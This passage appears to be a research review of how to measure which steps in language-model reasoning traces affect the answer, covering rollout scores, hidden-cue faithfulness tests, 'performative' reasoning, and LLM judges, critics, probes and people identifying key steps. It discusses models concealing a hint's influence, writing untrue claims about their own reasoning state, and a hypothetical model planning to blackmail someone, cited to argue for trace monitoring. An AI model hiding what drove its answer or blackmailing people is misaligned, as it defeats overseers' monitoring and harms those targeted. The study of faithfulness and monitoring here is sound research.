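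Much of this fall occurs because the answers became so predictable from the prompt that the steps had little left to change. If the model answers "not in the wrong" with probability $p$, the expected own-answer total for a trace is $1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p)$. The average of this total over many anecdotes can't exceed its value at the average $p$. With the cue, $p$ averages about .95, so the expected total is at most about .10. Without the cue, it could be as high as .47.

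One pair of traces concerns a man who had insulted a colleague to stop her unwanted advances. With the cue, the probability of the final answer, B, stays close to 1 throughout. The model explains "NTA", the forum's shorthand for "not the asshole", as "Never Too Agile". Near the end, it mentions the expert's opinion, takes it to indicate B, and adds that it needs to make sure. Neither passage changes the probability of B.

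The usual test with such cues counts a trace as faithful if the model follows the cue and mentions it. This trace would pass, although every step scores near zero. A flat series of scores therefore suggests that the answer was settled, but it doesn't show whether the model concealed what settled it, since a trace that never mentioned the expert could have the same scores.

Steps that score low when the prompt contains a cue may also still influence the answer. Macar and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at least ten percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the beginning of the trace into a prompt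 without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, then repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace.

Copying more of the trace made the model give the professor's answer more often, even though the prompt no longer included the hint. The copied text alone was enough to pass on the hint's influence. Doing the same with the moral anecdotes would show whether those steps could also lead the model to the expert's answer when the prompt doesn't mention the expert.

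The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. If 40 sentences together raise the share of an answer from .20 to .80, each adds .015 on average. That is far below the threshold of .1 and too small to detect with 50 or 100 rollouts. A researcher who looked at one sentence at a time would conclude that none mattered, even though together they raise the share by .60.

The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. If a hint keeps the model from writing a doubt that would have led to the right answer, there is no step to score.

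### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model can also settle on an answer without any cue and go on writing. *Reasoning Theater* calls such reasoning *performative*. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe of its internal activity gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and that confidence did not change.

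On MMLU, 215 of the 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces that the researchers examined were of this kind, with confidence at or above 90% throughout. They also measured how much faster a monitor reading the text improved at predicting the final answer than the probe did. A difference near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | .417 | .012 |
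| GPT-OSS 120B | .435 | .227 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's performative reasoning occurs almost entirely on the easier questions. GPT-OSS's figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones, so difficulty explains less of its performative reasoning.

The monitor could decline to name an answer until the text pointed to one. A gap therefore appears whenever a model could answer at once but considers the options first. People do this too when they check an answer they are already fairly sure of. "Performative" fits best when the model also writes something untrue about its own state, such as claiming that it still has to recall a term.

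The link between changes of course and shifts in the probe's confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other traces. Shifts in confidence tended to come before such steps for some combinations of model and questions, and after them for others.

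The researchers could also use the probe's confidence to decide when to stop the model. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right.

A flat own-answer score alone is not enough to conclude that the model did not use the step, because an answer can be predictable even when the model still has to work it out. In the Boolean example, forcing the model to answer before the first step would show whether it can evaluate the expression without writing anything down.

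### What a low score says about faithfulness

An own-answer score that is truly near zero, and not just a noisy estimate, supports only the claim that, given the text so far, the step made little difference to how often the model reached its answer. That is sometimes enough to show that a model has misdescribed its reasoning. Suppose it writes "this check convinces me that the answer is 30", but 95% of rollouts reach 30 cm whether they start before or after the check. The check may have been correct and worth making, but it did not make the model more likely to reach that answer.

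A score near zero is not enough evidence to call the step decorative. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully trust traces with many low-scoring steps as a record of how the model computes its answers. But a calculation can be an accurate record even if the model would reach the same answer without it. Their score gives better grounds for doubt than the own-answer score because it also tests whether the step can affect the answer when the earlier steps fail. The grounds for doubt are stronger still if the model follows the wrong numbers to a wrong answer despite a correct check in the trace.

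Zhao and colleagues also see low scores as a problem for *monitoring*, the practice of reading traces to catch harmful behaviour. A step's effect on the answer often doesn't matter for this purpose. Suppose a model in the email scenario would blackmail Kyle in every rollout. The probability of blackmail is then 1 throughout, so the sentence in which the model plans to threaten him has an own-answer score of zero. That sentence is still the most useful one in the trace for someone who wants to stop the email before it goes out.

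## Can a reader or another model tell from the text which steps matter?

Scoring one long trace can take 15,000 rollouts, so finding the important steps from the text alone would save a lot of compute. Researchers already use language models to read traces, for example to diagnose errors or grade solution steps. Du and colleagues tested how well such readers could find the consequential steps that their changepoint procedure had identified.

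### The judges and critics

The readers were four Qwen models with 1.7, 8, 27 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers used each model both as a *judge*, which they prompted to rate steps, and as a *critic*, which they first fine-tuned on steps with measured values.

Judges and critics both received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to rate. They could therefore see how the trace ended and whether its answer was right, unlike someone following the reasoning as it appears. They had no rollout results, and their instructions described the writer only as "a language model". This handicaps judges, because a step's score depends on how often this particular model would have gone wrong without it, but critics can learn the model's habits from their training data.

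The researchers asked the judges either to rate the step's advantage directly, on a scale from −1 to 1, or to estimate the probability that continuations from a prefix would reach the target answer. For the second method, the researchers subtracted the estimates for neighbouring prefixes. The main critics also predicted values, and the researchers calculated the scores from these in the same way.

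The main experiment used traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off. The critics were trained on 80% of the data from five benchmarks, then tested on the remaining 20% and on AMC 23, which was not used in training.

### Measuring success when few steps matter

Only 1.8% of steps in the first test set and 2.3% in AMC 23 were consequential for the model's own answer. A judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time but miss every consequential step. Du and colleagues therefore use *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and *recall*, the share of consequential steps that the judge flags, instead of accuracy.

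A reader who flags more steps usually gains recall and loses precision. The *precision-recall area* combines the two over all possible cut-offs. We can approximate it by ranking the steps from most to least important according to the reader, calculating the precision at each consequential step in the list, and averaging these figures. The table shows some possible rankings of 100 steps when two of the steps are consequential.

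| Where the two steps rank | Precision at the first | Precision at the second | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1st and 10th | 1.00 | .20 | .60 |
| 3rd and 8th | .33 | .25 | .29 |
| 15th and 31st | .07 | .06 | .07 |
| 50th and 100th | .02 | .02 | .02 |

In a large set of steps, a random ranking has an area about equal to the share of consequential steps, here about .02.

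Even a perfect reader would not reach 1, because the labels are estimated from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate a realistic maximum, the researchers split the rollouts at each prefix in half, ranked the steps by their scores in one half, and compared this ranking with labels from the other. The result, about .6, is their *noise ceiling*. They also calculated a more optimistic ceiling using labels from all the rollouts.

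A critic can exceed the noise ceiling, because scores measured with 25 rollouts are noisy and a critic that had learned the true values would not have this noise. When the researchers repeated the experiment on traces from Qwen3-8B, the largest critics in one comparison reached a precision of .63 to .64, above the ceiling of .57. A perfect reader might therefore do considerably better than .6, and the real gaps may be larger than reported.

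### Predicting the own-answer score

With the direct prompt, larger judges did better. The area rose from .021 for the smallest judge to .065 for Qwen3.6-27B on the first test set, and from .027 to .080 on AMC 23. Even the best judge was far below the ceiling. An area of .065 is similar to that of the fourth ranking in the table, where a reader has to read about 15 steps to find each consequential one.

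Judges that estimated values did no better than chance at any size, likely because scoring a step means subtracting one estimate from another, which compounds their errors. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1 and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 0.14, which is more than the threshold for a consequential step. Since there are about fifty other steps for each consequential one, errors this large could make many of those other steps look consequential.

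*C2-Faith* (2026), a test of language-model judges, also found that results depend on the form of the question. It replaced one step in a trace with another that did not follow from the earlier text. A DeepSeek model did best when judges had to decide whether a given step followed, but OpenAI's o4-mini did best when they had to find the replaced step in the whole trace. Every step shown in the first task was a replacement, so a judge that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

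Fine-tuning helped much more than using a larger judge, but mainly on wrong traces. The table gives the critics' results on the first test set. The last two columns cover the 0.5% of steps that each critic rated most important.

| Traces | Area, critics | Area, ceiling | Precision in top 0.5%, critics | Precision in top 0.5%, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | .28–.30 | about .6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
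| Correct answer | .065–.10 | .51–.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

Roughly 2% of the steps in each group are consequential, so a difference in rarity cannot explain the gap. Larger critics did hardly better than the smallest one.

Du and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Wrong traces often have a consequential step that states the final answer, and a critic can spot such a step without working out how the model reached that answer. Mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that led to a solution. One could separate the two explanations by removing the final-answer steps and scoring the critics again. If the area for wrong traces fell to about .10, the critics would have learned to do little more than recognise steps that state the final answer.

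The critic's input may also have helped it with wrong traces. If the correct answer is given as "30 cm" and the trace ends with "32 cm", the critic can look for the step where the trace goes wrong, such as the line that makes the hypotenuse 15. A correct trace has no such mismatch, and its consequential steps are often doubts and checks. These are hard to pick out because many similar-sounding doubts change nothing, like the first of the two remarks in the geometry trace.

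### Predicting the correct-answer score

The critics for the correct-answer score had areas between .028 and .092 on the first test set, against a ceiling of .60. Among the 0.5% of steps they rated highest, precision was 7% to 21%, compared with a ceiling of 57% to 62%.

Some of the difference from the own-answer results arises because only about 0.5% of steps in this test set were consequential for the correct answer. Suppose a critic finds half of all consequential steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its precision is 48% if 1.8% of steps are consequential, but only 20% if 0.5% are. A critic with the same skill therefore gets a lower area for the correct-answer score.

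Larger critics were better at predicting the correct-answer score, but not the own-answer score. For the correct-answer score, the area rose from .028 for the smallest critic to .092 for Qwen3.6-27B. One possible reason is that predicting this score takes more mathematical ability, because the critic has to judge whether an unfinished approach will work. A critic can partly predict the own-answer score by finding where the trace's final figure first appears.

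The order of the benchmarks also reversed between the two scores. For the own-answer score, the largest critic had an area of about .25 to .30 on the competition sets and .10 to .11 on GSM8K and MATH500. For the correct-answer score, results were best on GSM8K and worst on the competition sets. Rarity probably contributes here too, since few steps in wrong AIME traces can change the chance of a correct answer much. In a wrong trace on an easy GSM8K problem, the chance of success usually drops from a high level at some step, often because of a visible arithmetic error.

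Relative to chance, the critics for the correct-answer score did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones, the opposite of the own-answer result. Both scores give correct traces the same labels, so any difference in performance on those traces must come from the critics' training or instructions, not from the traces being easier to read under one score. The rest of the reversal comes from the wrong traces.

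Training a critic to predict a step's score directly, without going through values, almost matched the standard method for the own-answer score (.21 compared with .25 to .26), but for the correct-answer score its area was .006, close to chance. Noise may be the reason, since the true score of nearly every step is close to zero but the measured score can easily be off by .10. Most of what the critic learns from is then noise, whereas errors in values are small compared with their range of 0 to 1. Du and colleagues conclude that the correct-answer signal can only be learned through values. Their test supports this for critics with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters trained in one way.

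### A prompt that asked about the wrong answer

The direct prompt asked the judges how a step changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer. The researchers used the same prompt when they graded the judges on the correct-answer score, so those results have a flaw that the critics' results do not.

Comparing a judge's ratings with correct-answer scores instead of own-answer scores makes no difference on correct traces, where the two scores are the same. On wrong traces, it can penalise a good judge. If a step only moves probability from another wrong answer to the model's own, a good judge of how much the step affected the model's answer rates it highly. But the step's correct-answer score is zero, so the high rating counts against the judge.

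On the first test set, all the judges were at chance for the correct-answer score except Qwen3.6-27B with the direct prompt, which had an area of .013 compared with .005 by chance. These figures are weak evidence about how well judges could do if asked the right question. On AMC 23, the same judge matched the medium-sized critics, with an area of about .045, despite the mismatch between the question and the score. Judges also failed with the prompt that asked for values, which did name the correct answer. But they failed with that prompt on the own-answer score too, so this doesn't show that the correct-answer score is especially hard to judge.

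### Is the information missing from the text?

Du and colleagues conclude that a step's importance can only partly be judged from the text. They point out that the critics are powerful language models and that larger critics gained little on correct traces. They suggest that the text may contain little usable information about a step's advantage.

The prefix, the step, the model and its sampling settings together determine the true score exactly, so anyone who can run the model can recover the score from the text by sampling enough rollouts. The experiments measure only the "usable" part, which is how much of the score a particular reader can work out without sampling. That depends on how well the reader knows the model as well as on what the text contains. These readers did poorly, but the results set no upper limit on how well others could do.

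The critics also had little training data. About 1,200 of the 1,500 traces from the five benchmarks were available for training, compared with about 440,000 labelled solutions for Math-Shepherd. A shortage of data could keep larger critics from doing better, so the flat results for the own-answer score don't establish whether the text shows which steps affect the model's own answer.

A shortage of examples might explain part of the gap between wrong and correct traces. At least two thirds of the 1.7B model's consequential steps are in wrong traces, so the critics had at most 800 examples from correct traces to learn from. Training critics on increasingly large sets of traces would show whether their results on correct traces keep improving.

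The gap between wrong and correct traces reappeared when Qwen3-8B wrote the traces and in Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode. In thinking mode, the critics trained on 42,000 steps from AIME 24, and their areas were only .037 to .066, compared with a ceiling of about .3 and a chance level of .005. However, all these experiments used the same family of critics and similar training.

### Stronger judges and internal activations

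*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) ran a related test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the Qwen judges. Its aim was to find the best places in a trace to start new rollouts during training. For four open models, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer at up to 128 points in each trace, with 16 rollouts per point. GPT-5.5 then rated the importance of the steps from the text. The researchers kept the ten points it rated highest, joined the measured probabilities there with straight lines, and added up how far the other measurements lay from those lines. The total is low when the chosen points capture the main rises and falls in probability.

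For comparison, they also tested methods that use the model itself. One forces the model to answer at each point and looks for the largest changes between consecutive points. On AIME, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the methods of this kind that need no training. On GPQA-Diamond, its error was 6.04, only 1% to 2% higher than the 5.94 to 5.99 for the methods with access to the model. With 16 rollouts per point, much of the error is probably noise. The experiment suggests that a strong reader can compete with a quick measurement on the model. It doesn't show how many consequential steps GPT-5.5 would find in the data of Du and colleagues, because the two studies use different measures of success.

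In a second comparison, the model's internal activity seems to be a better guide to which steps matter than the text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied correct traces from five models on problems that the models usually got wrong without reasoning. They called a step important if it belonged to a small set of steps that still led to the correct forced answer, but no longer did if another step was removed. Their probes of the models' internal activity distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which read the text, reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

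Gemini was also poor at identifying which steps could be removed. When the researchers removed steps in the order it suggested, 31% to 43% of the steps remained. Removing them in random order left fewer steps for every model and set of problems, between 22% and 33%.

But the comparison doesn't separate two differences between Gemini and the probes. The probes used a model's internal activity and had trained on labelled steps, while Gemini read the text and had seen no examples. Nikankin and colleagues also gave each trace to a different model and trained a probe on *that* model's internal activity. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the model that wrote the trace. The second model had only the problem and the text, so the text must have contained enough information for a trained reader to identify the important steps.

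This weakens the case that the information is missing, although removability is not the same as advantage. A step that the model needs but nearly always writes counts as important when measured by removability, but its advantage is near zero. The researchers also left out the steps that fell between clearly removable and clearly important, which made the task easier in one respect.

### What this means for process reward models

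A process reward model also scores steps by reading them, so it may share the critics' weakness. It could estimate a solution's chance of success fairly well and still be poor at finding the step that changed that chance. This matters more for deciding which steps to reward in training than for choosing among complete solutions. Training on correct solutions mostly reinforces what they contain, and in those solutions more than 80% of the steps that the critics rated highest were not consequential. The process reward models that developers use were trained on far more data than the critics, so finding out whether they do better would require testing them on the same labels.

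A critic could still help to shortlist steps in wrong traces. About 60% of the steps it ranks in the top 0.5% are consequential, and rollouts could confirm which ones. But these are only about 15% of all the consequential steps, since they make up 0.3% of steps (60% of 0.5%) and about 2% of steps are consequential.

### Can people tell?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 people on a related task. Each participant read parts of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple GSM8K problems. In each of 50 questions, they picked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were missing. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right 40% of the time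 (the paper's abstract gives 42%). People with scientific training did no better, and neither did those who took longer.

One question concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something else only when "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was removed, in which case it started with "So first, maybe I should find". It still wrote the original sentence without the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, perhaps because the question also gives the distance.

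This shows that people are bad at predicting how deleting a sentence affects the wording of a later one. It is weaker evidence that they are bad at finding the steps that affect the final answer. The models solved every problem in the test, so few steps could have had a large effect on the answer. Deleting "let me break this down" can change the next sentence without changing the result. Levy and colleagues also found that people were correct 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3-32B's, so the difficulty depends on which model's trace people read.

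A reader, whether a person or another model, sees only the continuation that the model wrote, while a step's score depends on the ones it might have written instead. For this reason, Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to judge what caused an outcome. When a reader suspects that a particular step matters, a few rollouts can help. For the remark about point A in the geometry trace, about 10 of 20 rollouts from before the remark would typically reach the model's answer, compared with about 19 of 20 from after it.
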